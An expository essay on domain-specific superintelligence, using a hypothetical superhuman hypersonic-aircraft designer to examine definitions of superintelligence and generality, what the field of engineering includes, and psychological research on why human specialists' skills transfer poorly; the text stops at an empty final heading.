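# Domain-Specific Superintelligence and the Limits of Narrow Expertise

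## What a domain-specific superintelligence is

A domain-specific superintelligence is an AI system that vastly outperforms the best humans in one field. An engineering superintelligence, for example, would design a better aircraft than the best design office in the world. The definition leaves open whether the same system could also draft a contract or treat a patient.

Domain-specific superintelligence is a narrower version of an older idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to what he called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

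Half a century later, Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, tentatively defined superintelligence as a mind whose abilities go far beyond human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This allows a few exceptions, unlike Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity. Bostrom also describes superintelligence more loosely, and by his own admission vaguely, as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many domains (quoted in a critique by Wilks, 2019). The best human minds are the right standard for a specialist system, one built or trained for a single field. Nobody would call an ordinary structural analysis program a superintelligence, though it already beats the average person at working out the stresses in a wing.

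Bostrom also allows for superintelligence in a single domain. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to augment human intellect, describe domain-specific superintelligences as systems that vastly surpass human performance in particular domains and have no application outside them. Their examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. The second condition, having no outside application, is their own interpretation, and it makes every domain-specific superintelligence narrow by definition. Whether a system that had mastered engineering would be useless elsewhere is better settled by evidence about how such systems work.

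Engineering is a more interesting case than chess under Good's argument, because his intelligence explosion requires only one intellectual skill, designing machines. A system with that skill and no ability in law or poetry would still satisfy the premise, provided it could design computers and their software, which an aircraft designer may know little about.

### Performance within a field

"Outperforms" covers a wide range. Writers on AI safety have a scale of five grades for it, which looks like this when the field is aircraft design and the comparison is with working engineers:

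| Grade | Performance in the field | In aircraft design |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans | Most engineers could improve the design |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others | Sound structures, clumsy controls |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time | Usually the best entry in a competition, now and then second to a leading firm |
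| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin | The best entry every time, and by a long way |
| Optimal | Impossible to do better | No other design would serve the purpose better |

A domain-specific superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman, which is possible only in a field where the best human work leaves room for improvement. Noughts and crosses leaves no room, because a careful child can draw against a program that plays perfectly. Physics also limits how good aircraft can be, but it is hard to say how far the best current designs are from that limit.

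A system can play better than any human without playing perfectly. Stockfish, a free chess program, is far stronger than any human player. Yet a commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an online post, points to chess problems a couple of hundred moves deep in which a person can see that every move is forced, but the computer fails because there are too many branches to search. A comment thread is weak evidence about how often this happens, and the same thread mentions recent progress, but one clear case is enough to show that a superhuman system can have gaps that a person can spot. Similarly, an engineer checking a superhuman aircraft design might find a real mistake in it.

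Performance also depends on the test. Good noticed that a chess program could beat a grandmaster using only a stored opening trap, which he called a "hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that a program would have to rely on the general principles of chess. Similarly, an aircraft design system might score well by returning a lightly altered copy of an existing airliner, but the buyer would learn little about what the system could do with an unfamiliar specification.

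"The best humans" is also ambiguous, because it could mean individuals or teams. Good compares a machine with a single man. But no single person designs a modern airliner, and a system could surpass every individual engineer and still achieve less than a large firm. For engineering, the sensible comparison is with the best organised team, which is a much higher standard than chess or Go requires.

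### The grid of performance and generality

The five grades describe one field at a time. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) added a second dimension with a grid that sorts systems by depth (how well they perform) and breadth (how general they are). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine with the breadth of ability that people have.

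Depth has six levels, from Level 0 (no AI) and Level 1 ("emerging") up to Level 5 (superhuman). *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives thresholds for the upper four levels by the share of people the system outperforms: more than 50% for competent, 90% for expert, 99% for virtuoso, and everyone for superhuman. On the breadth axis, a narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

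An adapted version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts Stockfish, AlphaZero and AlphaFold in the cell for superhuman narrow AI and marks the cell for artificial superintelligence "not yet achieved". AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows Morris and colleagues in rating it superhuman because it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. The comparison is a little odd, since biologists have mostly established protein structures by experiment rather than by unaided prediction.

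A system can get better at a task without becoming any more general. In his survey of game-playing programs, Bostrom put Go programs at the level of a very strong amateur in 2012 and guessed that one might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated one of the world's leading professionals in 2016. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* describes AlphaGo as not competent at anything other than Go.

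An engineering superintelligence is hard to place. Level 5 requires a system to outperform everyone but sets no minimum margin, so a weakly superhuman program might reach that level without being a superintelligence. The columns are a poor fit too. Aircraft design combines aerodynamics, structures, propulsion and control, which is much more than one clearly scoped task but far from everything. Engineering seems to belong in the adapted grid's middle column, "broad", which covers a diverse and complex set of tasks across multiple domains.

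A domain-specific superintelligence could also start out more general than the examples suggest. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that essentially all AI systems in use were narrow, but by 2025 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described a clear trend towards flexible, generalist systems. A developer who wanted a superhuman aircraft designer today might well start with a general system already trained across many fields and improve its engineering ability.

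### Three meanings of "general"

Part of the trouble with the breadth axis is that people use "general" for different properties.

"General" can mean able to do many tasks. Good and Bostrom both use this sense and define superintelligence by performance. Under their definitions, a general superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of interest.

Generality can mean the ability to learn many tasks. Bostrom describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and "an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across a wide range of domains. Such a machine might start out knowing nothing about aircraft and be a fair designer of them some weeks later. The general column of the "Levels of AGI" grid counts learning new skills as one of the tasks a general system performs, so it does not treat learning as separate from performing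 tasks.

A system can also be general in effect, meaning that it can bring about results in many fields, either directly or indirectly. Its direct reach covers the tasks it can do itself. Its indirect reach covers the tasks it can get done by first building or improving something else that can do them. Bostrom mentions in passing that the programmers who build statistical translation systems need not speak the languages involved. A programmer who cannot translate a sentence of Hungarian can still get a million sentences translated this way, so translating Hungarian is within the programmer's indirect reach but outside their direct reach.

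In principle, a system can have some of these properties without others. A library of ten thousand single-purpose programs can do many tasks without being able to learn any. A newborn child has hardly any skills yet but can learn almost any human skill. An engineering system that could build good translators, diagnostic tools and trading programs would be general in effect, even if it never did any of those tasks itself.

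### Learning ability and competence

Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that the standard definitions of superintelligence had obscured the difference between learning and doing. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he pointed out that we call children intelligent because they can learn, not because they perform at a high level in any particular area, whereas we call experts intelligent because of what they can do. In principle, an expert could lose the ability to learn and keep the expertise. For example, an aircraft engineer who could no longer form new memories could still look at a drawing and see that the tail was too small.

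Competence is what a system can already do, and learning ability is how quickly and widely it can acquire new competence. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) argued from the example of infants that general mechanisms with very little specific content must be enough for open-ended learning, since infants start with no vocabulary or grammar of any particular language and can grow into professors. He contrasted this learning ability with competencies that are "narrow, yet powerful". One of his examples, part of a proposal for making such systems safe, is a system with superintelligent skill at the joint structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft design.

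The infant and the aircraft designer could even be the same system at different times. A developer might take a general learner, teach it only what hypersonic flight requires, and then switch off its learning. The system would then no longer be general.

### How developers make present systems

Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which together turn an input such as a sentence or a board position into an output such as the next word or a move. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs improve. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the network learns to predict parts of a very large body of data from other parts. A language model is a network pretrained on text, though many now handle images and computer code as well. Fine-tuning shapes what the pretrained network does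 by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as worked problems in structural engineering. In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AlphaZero learned its games this way by playing against itself. In 1965, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

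This process illustrates Drexler's distinction. The training method can be short and general, while the competence ends up in the weights, which he described as megabytes of opaque numbers and which are now much larger. DeepMind used one learning method for all of AlphaZero's games but trained a separate network for each, so the method was more general than any of the players it produced. Developers also commonly fix a system's weights before releasing it, and it can then work without changing them. Language models blur the distinction somewhat, because even with fixed weights they can pick up an unfamiliar notation or procedure from a few examples in their instructions and use it for the rest of the session. What they pick up is lost when the session ends unless someone stores it or trains on it.

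### Two separate judgements

Anyone assessing an engineering superintelligence needs to know whether it would be general in effect and whether it would have the limits of a human specialist. Human specialists typically spend years reaching the top of one field and are not much better than anyone else outside it.

These are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse because a person with ordinary limits usually has limited effects too. A machine could be free of the specialist's limits and still not be general. If a system could move from gliders to hypersonic aircraft in an afternoon without losing skill with either, but its developers had given it no means of doing anything except building airframes, its results would stay within aviation.

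Conversely, a system might be like a middle-aged engineer, slow to learn a second discipline and ordinary outside its own, yet still have very wide effects if it specialized in designing computer chips or other AI systems. Erler and Müller expect that even a world with only domain-specific superintelligences could see serious social disruption, with many human occupations losing their relevance. They also think such a world might not last, since some might conjecture that general systems would soon follow.

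## Deciding what the field includes

Whether an engineering superintelligence would be general depends partly on what counts as engineering. If the job is only to find the best shape for a wing, a system could be the best engineer in the world and know nothing about people, but it would have to know something about them if the job included persuading a bank to pay for the wing.

Listing tasks is a practical way to decide what a field includes. Suppose an airline wants an aircraft that can carry fifty passengers across the Pacific at hypersonic speed (more than about five times the speed of sound). At that speed the air heats the skin so much that the shape, structure and cooling all depend on one another. Many jobs must be done between the airline's first idea and the first paying passenger. For each job, we can ask how much knowledge of people and institutions it requires, and how anyone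 would tell whether the result was good. The table sorts the jobs under narrow, middle and broad readings of "engineering", each including the one before.

| Reading | Tasks | Knowledge of people and institutions | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: parts that meet a written specification | Shape the engine's air intake, size the wing ribs, lay out cooling channels behind the nose | Almost none, since the specification already states what people want | A simulator's score, often within hours |
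| Middle: the whole aircraft, with its software and control systems | Write a specification for each subsystem, settle conflicts over weight and heat, design the flight computers and their programs, plan the tests | How pilots react to alarms, where a mechanic's hand will fit, what factories can make | Simulation, then ground rigs, then test flights, over several years |
| Broad: an aircraft in service | Find out what airlines will buy, raise the money, agree safety rules with the aviation authority, run the suppliers and the factory, deal with complaints about noise | Law, finance, politics, and the interests of particular people | Signed contracts, a safety certificate, orders, years of safe flying |

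### Parts that a simulator can score

On the narrow reading of the field, someone other than the program has already decided what to build. For example, an engineer asks for a nose panel that weighs less than forty kilograms and survives an hour at 1,000°C, and the program proposes thousands of designs, simulates each one and keeps the best.

Software of this kind dates back to at least the 1980s. *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) described "silicon compilers", which turned a specification of a chip's function into a detailed layout with little or no human help. It also described EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that searched for new rules of thumb as well as new designs. Lenat gave EURISKO a battle simulator and the two hundred pages of rules for a futuristic naval war game, and left it to design fleets overnight. Each morning he threw out the weaker designs. Lenat and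 EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit.

The war game suited EURISKO because two hundred pages of rules covered everything that could matter to a fleet. No simulator of hypersonic flight is that complete. A panel can score well because the simulator models heat incorrectly, and engineers may discover the error only when they test the panel in a hot wind tunnel. Someone therefore has to judge when to trust the simulator, which requires knowledge of physics but little knowledge of people.

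### The whole aircraft

Designing the whole aircraft means writing the specifications as well as meeting them. In the 2015 report that proposed a superintelligent designer of hypersonic aircraft, Drexler described how engineering organisations break the requirements for a whole system into requirements for subsystems, and then into specialities such as structures and electronics. Information also has to flow back up. The wing designers may find that they can meet their weight limit only by moving some of the fuel, which changes the aircraft's balance and therefore its control software.

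Somebody has to settle these conflicts. *On the use of coordination strategies in complex engineered system design projects* is an interview study at two large aerospace organisations. It treats coordination as something individuals achieve through their own behaviour, whereas earlier literature mostly prescribed strategies for it. A single system that designed everything could skip much of this work because it would have no other department to consult, but it would still need to know, for example, how a tired pilot responds to two alarms at once.

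The middle reading also includes building other minds, even if they are small ones at first, because designing software, chips and AI systems is itself engineering. A hypersonic airliner would need control software that reacts faster than a pilot, computers that tolerate heat, and perhaps a neural network that recognises a failing engine from its vibrations. Building such systems could greatly extend the system's indirect reach. Anyone who wants to exclude this work has to do so explicitly, for example by limiting the field to airframes and engines and buying the electronics from someone else.

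### An aircraft in service

James Trevelyan, an engineer at the University of Western Australia, divides engineering into prediction and delivery. Prediction relies on engineering science, which is about the only part of engineering that universities teach extensively. Delivery means producing something that matches the prediction, which engineers do almost entirely through "artisans, labourers, contractors and suppliers" (Trevelyan, 2008). Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, went further in 1990, saying that engineering "functions inseparably from the society of which it is part" (quoted in *Engineering practice as an emerging field of inquiry*).

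For the hypersonic airliner, delivery would include a long negotiation with the aviation authority. Nobody has certified a passenger aircraft of this kind, so the authority and the manufacturer would first have to agree on what evidence of safety would be enough. On the broad reading, tests of success are also slow, and many happen only once. A manufacturer can try ten thousand wing designs in a simulator and keep the best one, but it can't do the same with pitches to an investor.

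A design can also succeed under one definition of the field and fail under another. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for almost three decades, but only two airlines bought it.

### How engineers spend their time

Studies of engineers at work give some idea of how much of the job the narrow reading leaves out. Trevelyan and Tilli (2008), in *Longitudinal Study of Australian Engineering Graduates*, recruited 192 new graduates from many branches of engineering and surveyed them online every few months. In their first year of work, the graduates estimated that they spent about 60% of their time interacting with other people. Trevelyan (2010), in *Mind the Gaps*, divides this into about 32% of working time in conversation, face to face or by telephone, and 28% in writing.

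These figures are the graduates' own estimates, and they describe beginners. The written part also includes reports and specifications, some of which a design system would have to produce even on the middle reading. So 60% is probably too high as a measure of negotiation.

A better method is to interrupt people and ask what they are doing. For *An empirical analysis of engineers' information behaviors*, Robinson (2010) gave 78 design engineers handheld computers that prompted them once an hour for 20 working days. The engineers spent 55.75% of their time acquiring and providing information, whether through colleagues, documents or databases. They also spent substantially more time receiving information they had not asked for than information they had requested. This is a problem for the narrow reading, because unrequested information can include facts that nobody would have thought to put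 in the specification, such as a colleague's passing mention that a supplier is about to drop a certain alloy.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers sort the activities. *The Development and Piloting of a Novel Methodology* (Robinson, 2005) describes a 1993 study in which Hales observed 27 designers working on a test rig for a gasifier. Hales found that they spent 47% of their time on the recognised steps of the design process. When he sorted the same observations into more detailed categories, design techniques took only 22%, the same share as reviewing and reporting. The change in categories alone cut the measured share of design work by more than half.

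Robinson tested his own method on ten junior designers at Rolls-Royce, the engine maker. Each time an alarm went off, they recorded their current activity, and the share of alarms that found them at an activity gave an estimate of the share of time they spent on it:

share of time on activity A = (alarms during activity A) ÷ (all alarms answered)

Solo technical work accounted for 81 of the 214 alarms answered, or 37.85%. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error would be six or seven percentage points either way, and several answers from the same person are not independent. Robinson thought the pilot was too small to support findings. He calculated that he would need 11,909 answers to measure an activity that takes fifteen minutes a day to within 10% of its true value.

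Interviews can reveal work that engineers don't think to name. Trevelyan also interviewed 70 people about engineering practice and sorted what they told him into 85 aspects of the work. The most prominent group of aspects, with 27% of the references, was coordinating and working with other people. Yet no engineer specifically named coordination as part of the job. They described it in fragments while telling stories about something else. A system that learned engineering from engineers' descriptions of their jobs might therefore miss coordination.

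Louis Bucciarelli, an engineer who studied design teams, made a similar point about documents. In a passage from his book *Designing Engineers*, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *You have to go there* (2021), he argues that an observer has to watch designing happen, because the finished object and the paperwork do not preserve the process. He also expected participants' accounts to conflict, since they had different interests and responsibilities. If he is right, a system trained on drawings, reports and finished aircraft would learn a great deal about aircraft but much less about how people agreed on their design.

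Design is also only part of engineering. Paretti, Ott and colleagues, in *But Is It Really Design?* (2026), interviewed 29 mechanical engineering graduates of one American university three months into their first jobs. Only six were design engineers, and two of those chose existing components for custom trucks. Another six kept production lines running or improved them, and two analysed markets. The sample is small and includes no one from a dedicated aerospace sector, but aircraft factories also need people to keep production lines running.

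None of these studies measures how much social skill a machine would need. People hold meetings partly because each person knows only part of the design, and a single system with all of that information would need less discussion. It would still have to work with people outside the design team, such as airlines, regulators and suppliers. That work might take few hours, but it could still determine whether the aircraft gets built.

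### Technical AI and social AI

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divided artificial intelligence along much the same line, into "technical AI" and "social AI", though a single system could be both. Technical AI is adapted to the physical world, and he expected it to lead to automated engineering and scientific inquiry. Social AI is adapted to human minds and leads towards machines that could pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a person in a typed conversation.

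Drexler thought that an advanced automated engineering system might be easier to build than a machine that could pass the Turing test. A machine needs knowledge and intelligence to pass, but it also has to imitate the human forms of them, which is a more specialised challenge. An engineering system can design a wing by any method that works, without imitating how a human would think about it.

The argument assumes that engineering begins once somebody has stated the goal. In Drexler's picture of the future, an engineer sits at a screen, types in goals and sketches ideas, and the system refines and tests them. Over time the goals become more general, until automated systems "evolve passenger jets having maximum safety and economy". These two aims conflict, because a stronger structure weighs more and burns more fuel. Physics does not determine how much extra fuel a small reduction in risk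 is worth, and the airline, the regulator and the passengers may disagree about this.

By 2015 Drexler had included the conversation in his design, but assigned it to separate components. A "chat-and-sketch bot" would discuss requirements with the user, and a specification generator would translate them into a formal and essentially physical description of the task. Other components would generate designs, test them in simulation and store good ones in a catalogue. An explainer would translate back for the user and report requirements that were ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible. Drexler wrote that the human interface plays no role in engineering tasks as such, so the engineering competence lies in the components behind it.

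This describes the narrow reading well and shows how little social knowledge the designing components might need. It works less well for the whole aircraft. If the explainer reports that no design can meet both the noise limit and the range requirement, someone has to decide which to relax, and the design components' next steps all depend on that decision. If the interface leaves it to the user, then the user is doing part of the engineering, at least on the middle reading, and the system's performance in the field depends partly on the user's skill.

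Technical and social AI have also developed together more than the division suggests. The same language models that people chat with write programs and do other technical work. It may still be possible to separate the two kinds of ability, but the common way of building systems today does not.

### Which engineering tasks are AI-complete?

Computer scientists informally call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence. A machine that could do an AI-complete task could do more or less any intellectual task that people can. If some engineering task were AI-complete, building a superhuman system for the field that includes it would require building a general one.

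The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. An efficient method for solving any NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in a large class, and mathematicians can prove this by showing how to translate one problem into another. There are no such proofs for AI-completeness, so calling a task AI-complete is a guess about how much knowledge and ability it would require.

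Some of these guesses have fared badly. Translation was a popular candidate because a translator often has to understand the subject to choose the right meaning of a word, but useful translation programs appeared well before any system with broad abilities. Flawless translation of any text still seems to require broad understanding. Whether a task is AI-complete therefore depends on how well it must be done, and the standard for a superintelligence is very high. A narrow system might write an adequate safety case for an aircraft, while only a general one could write a better case than the best team of human specialists.

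The most plausible candidates in engineering are tasks where almost any fact about the world might matter. Negotiating with the aviation authority is a better candidate than sizing a wing rib, which depends on loads, materials and shapes. The authority's officials may ask whether frightened passengers will stop to collect their luggage during an evacuation, or what happens when an airline in financial trouble delays its maintenance. An investor might want to talk about oil prices or the next election. Working out what customers want is also open-ended, since they may not know until they see a design they dislike.

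A task can be hard to put into words without being AI-complete. Trevelyan and Tilli mention judging whether a beam is straight enough for its purpose or whether the paint on a cabinet is good enough. Engineers know these standards but rarely write them down. But a system could plausibly learn to recognise a good paint finish from a few thousand examples of cabinets that inspectors had accepted or rejected, without learning about unrelated subjects such as elections.

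The narrow reading probably contains no AI-complete tasks, and the broad reading contains several candidates. The middle reading is uncertain because, although most of it concerns machines, a cockpit has to suit every pilot who will use it, including those who behave in ways the designers did not expect.

### Keeping to one definition

Arguments about engineering superintelligence often go wrong because the definition of the field shifts. One common error is to define the field by a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a method of scoring. Benchmarks tend to use questions whose answers a program can check, so they tend to measure the narrow reading of the field, whatever their titles suggest. Paretti and colleagues interviewed new engineers, one of whom had worked out whether certain welds would bear a given stress and then written a package of calculations to tell the government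 whether the weld was good enough. A benchmark could easily include the stress calculation but would probably leave out the government's reaction to the package.

Another error is to widen the definition halfway through an argument. Someone might argue that engineering suits AI because simulators can score designs easily and a system can practise millions of times. They then point out that engineering includes raising money and winning over regulators, and conclude that an engineering superintelligence would be a master of persuasion. But the point about simulators and practice applies only to the narrow reading of engineering, so it gives no reason to expect the skill with investors that the broad reading includes.

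The same mistake happens in reverse. Someone might promise that a system will deliver a hypersonic airliner within five years and then, when asked about the risks, describe it as a harmless tool limited to physics. Such a tool would leave the financing, certification and sales to people, which makes the five-year promise much harder to believe.

On the broad reading, an engineering superintelligence would by definition be superhuman at finance, law and negotiation, so whether it is general would be largely a question of what "engineering" means. On the narrow reading, it is almost as easy to conclude that the system is not general, at least for direct reach. The middle reading is the most useful to argue about, because it covers what most people mean by designing an aircraft and does not settle in advance how much else the designer can do.

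## Finding out why human specialists are limited

An engineer who has spent twenty years designing wings usually can't design a jet engine to the same standard, or set a broken leg. One possible reason is that the engineer never had time to learn about engines. Another is that skill at designing wings consists largely of knowledge that doesn't help with engines. Machines might share only some of these limits, so separating them is useful. Psychologists and economists have studied most of them one at a time, in people ranging from schoolchildren to chess masters.

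### How far practice carries over

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. It is called near transfer when the tasks are similar, such as flying two models of glider, and far transfer when they are not, such as playing chess and doing algebra. In negative transfer, learning one task makes performance at the other worse.

Many teachers around 1900 believed that school exercises strengthened general powers such as attention and accuracy. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this by asking six people to estimate the areas of about 125 pieces of paper cut into various shapes. Each person then practised by guessing the areas of rectangles a thousand or more times, checking the true figure after each guess. Afterwards they estimated the original pieces again.

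By the end of practice, their average errors on the rectangles ranged from 0.4 to 4 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, the errors ranged from about 5 to 21, and two of the six people did worse than before. The person who improved most on the new shapes had noticed that their guesses tended to be wrong in one direction and learned to correct for it, which helps with circles as much as with rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves performance on another only where the two share "identical elements".

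The results were much the same when five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. The practice helped only partly with other pairs of letters, and accuracy improved most for pairs that included one of the practised letters. Eight other people who took some of the tests twice without practising in between also got faster, by 5% to 14%, so some of the trained group's gain in speed came from taking the test again.

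One person's results even hinted at negative transfer. After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, this person made 50 errors in marking other parts of speech, compared with 15 before, and saved less than two minutes out of more than forty. But Thorndike and Woodworth warned against reading much into any individual result. They also tested only how well people performed after training, not how quickly they could then improve. A wing designer might do badly with engines on the first day and still learn about them faster than a beginner.

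A century later, psychologists were still arguing about far transfer. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) attributed much of the disagreement to researchers comparing different kinds of distance. They proposed nine dimensions. Three describe what a person has learned, and six describe how the new setting differs from the old one. The table uses a wing designer as the example.

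| Dimension | What can vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A formula for rib thickness, or the idea of following a load to the ground |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | Finishing a calculation sooner, or choosing a better one |
| Memory demands | Using a skill on request or thinking of it unprompted | A colleague suggests the method, or nobody does |
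| Knowledge domain | The subject | From wings to bridges |
| Physical context | The place | From a classroom to a hangar |
| Temporal context | The delay | The next day, or ten years later |
| Functional context | The purpose | From an examination to a paying job |
| Social context | The company | Alone, or in a team |
| Modality | The form of the task | From a written problem to a physical model |

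Barnett and Ceci concluded that looking for one figure for the size of far transfer was a mistake, and that there was substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions. Whether people have to recall a method unprompted may matter a great deal in practice, since an engineer who would never think of applying a method from bridges might use it perfectly well when a colleague suggests it. Researchers still mean different things by a "new context", and *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* gives this as one reason they can't agree on when skills carry over.

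### Chess, music and memory training

The evidence against far transfer is strongest for courses meant to make children cleverer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) brings together three meta-analyses, covering chess lessons, music lessons and training in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. The outcomes included intelligence tests, mathematics and reading.

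The results look mildly encouraging at first. Children trained in chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than untrained children. The difference was 0.16 for music training and 0.12 for working memory training. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.34 would move an average child past about 13% of the others.

However, the results depended heavily on what the other children were doing. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active control group does some other new activity, so that its members are as excited as the treatment group and also expect to improve.

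| Comparison | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, far transfer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working-memory training, other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

With active controls, far transfer almost disappeared, while near transfer to other memory tasks hardly changed. Only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and it found a gain of 0.10. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs and suggested that funders seriously consider no longer paying for this type of research.

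Music may be an exception. Sala and Gobet analysed musical training again in 2020 and still found no overall effect in the better-designed studies. In *Near and far transfer* (2022), Bigand and Tillmann accept that most cognitive training has shown no far transfer, but they reanalysed the music data and found a significant benefit. They objected that the 2020 analysis had left out tests close to what the music groups practised but kept tests close to what the control groups practised, which would make musical training look less effective than it was.

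These experiments tested children and young adolescents after a course of lessons, so they are weak evidence about an engineer with twenty years of experience. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (2016) studied experts. They first showed that they were good at a familiar task, but their performance fell sharply on a version with the same logical structure and none of the usual contextual cues. They improved with repetition, though apparently more by finding new rules of thumb than by recognising the structure they already knew.

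### Patterns that belong to one field

Chess is useful for studying what experts know because ratings measure skill precisely and a researcher can rearrange the pieces. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players, but can rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In real positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

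Chase and Simon proposed that a chess master sees a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five chunks and each contains four or five pieces, the master can remember 20 pieces or more. This would explain why masters recall random boards less well, since these have few familiar groups and each piece takes up a separate place in memory. An exceptional general memory would have worked on random boards too. Masters also recall positions less well in mirror image, which suggests that many chunks include the particular squares the pieces stand on.

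With only three players, the experiment could easily miss a small difference. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random positions and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, in which the master averaged two pieces and the beginner three. If skill made no difference and each experiment were like a coin toss, the chance of 12 or more wins would be:

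(13 + 1) ÷ 2¹³ = 14 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.0017

The advantage on random boards was still small. Players remembered about one more piece for every 400 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, compared with about five more on real positions. Gobet and Simon explained this small advantage by noting that a random board sometimes contains a familiar group of pieces by chance, and a master knows more groups. A later meta-analysis, *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (2016), extended the finding beyond chess. The correction supports the idea that expertise depends on a large store of patterns, but rules out the claim that expertise is worthless once the material loses its usual order.

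A similar trick can greatly extend a person's memory for one kind of material. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a college student who practised remembering strings of digits for more than a year and went from about seven digits to 70 or more. He was a runner, and he grouped the digits into race times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could again remember only about seven.

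An experienced aerodynamicist probably has a comparable store of patterns, such as airflow shapes that tend to cause trouble at the tail. These patterns would be somewhat useful to a racing car designer but almost useless to a lawyer.

### Chemists in the Ministry of Agriculture

Experts might still be able to use a general problem-solving method in a new field, even if the facts and patterns they know don't apply there. James Voss and colleagues tested this in 1983 with a problem about Soviet farming. As Schunn and Anderson describe it, participants imagined running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and explained how they would increase production. They included political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised elsewhere, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

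The Soviet specialists spent much of their answers working out what the problem was. They considered its history, what earlier governments had tried, and what the political system would allow. The chemists had years of training in scientific reasoning but answered more like the undergraduates, moving quickly to a list of remedies. Political scientists from other specialities knew less about Soviet farms, but their approach was closer to the specialists'.

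Nobody could try out these plans, so the experiment compared how people reasoned and didn't measure harvests. It suggests that a method can be useful across more subjects than detailed knowledge can, but only if those subjects are related. Schraagen reached a similar conclusion in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, after asking people with different amounts of experience to design an experiment on an unfamiliar topic. The experts partly made up for their lack of knowledge of the topic by dividing the problem into smaller ones and solving them in a definite order. Similarly, a wing designer new to engines would presumably know to ask for the loads, the temperatures and the failure record before drawing anything.

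### Familiar solutions that block better ones

Knowledge can also hinder specialists within their own field. Psychologists call this fixation, or the Einstellung effect. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet measured it in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008) by giving chess players positions that could be won by a well-known sequence of moves or by a less familiar one that was shorter and therefore better.

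Many strong chess players found the familiar solution but missed the shorter one, which they could find when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. In related work, the same researchers tracked players' eyes and found that players who said they were looking for something better kept looking at squares that mattered to the solution they already had.

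The strongest players were less affected, and grandmasters could usually find the shorter win. This counts against the idea that expertise makes people steadily more rigid. Strong players may know more alternatives, so the better solution is familiar to them too. If so, fixation would be worst among people who know one good answer well and few others.

Fixation can also affect simple tasks outside the field. *Expertise as mental set* reports three experiments in which people who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little had to find one word that went with three others. Given "plate", "broken" and "shot", a baseball expert tends to think of "home", from home plate, and has more trouble reaching the answer, "glass". A strong association might mislead a wing designer in the same way, into choosing an aluminium rib for an aircraft whose skin will be far too hot for aluminium.

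### Learning from results

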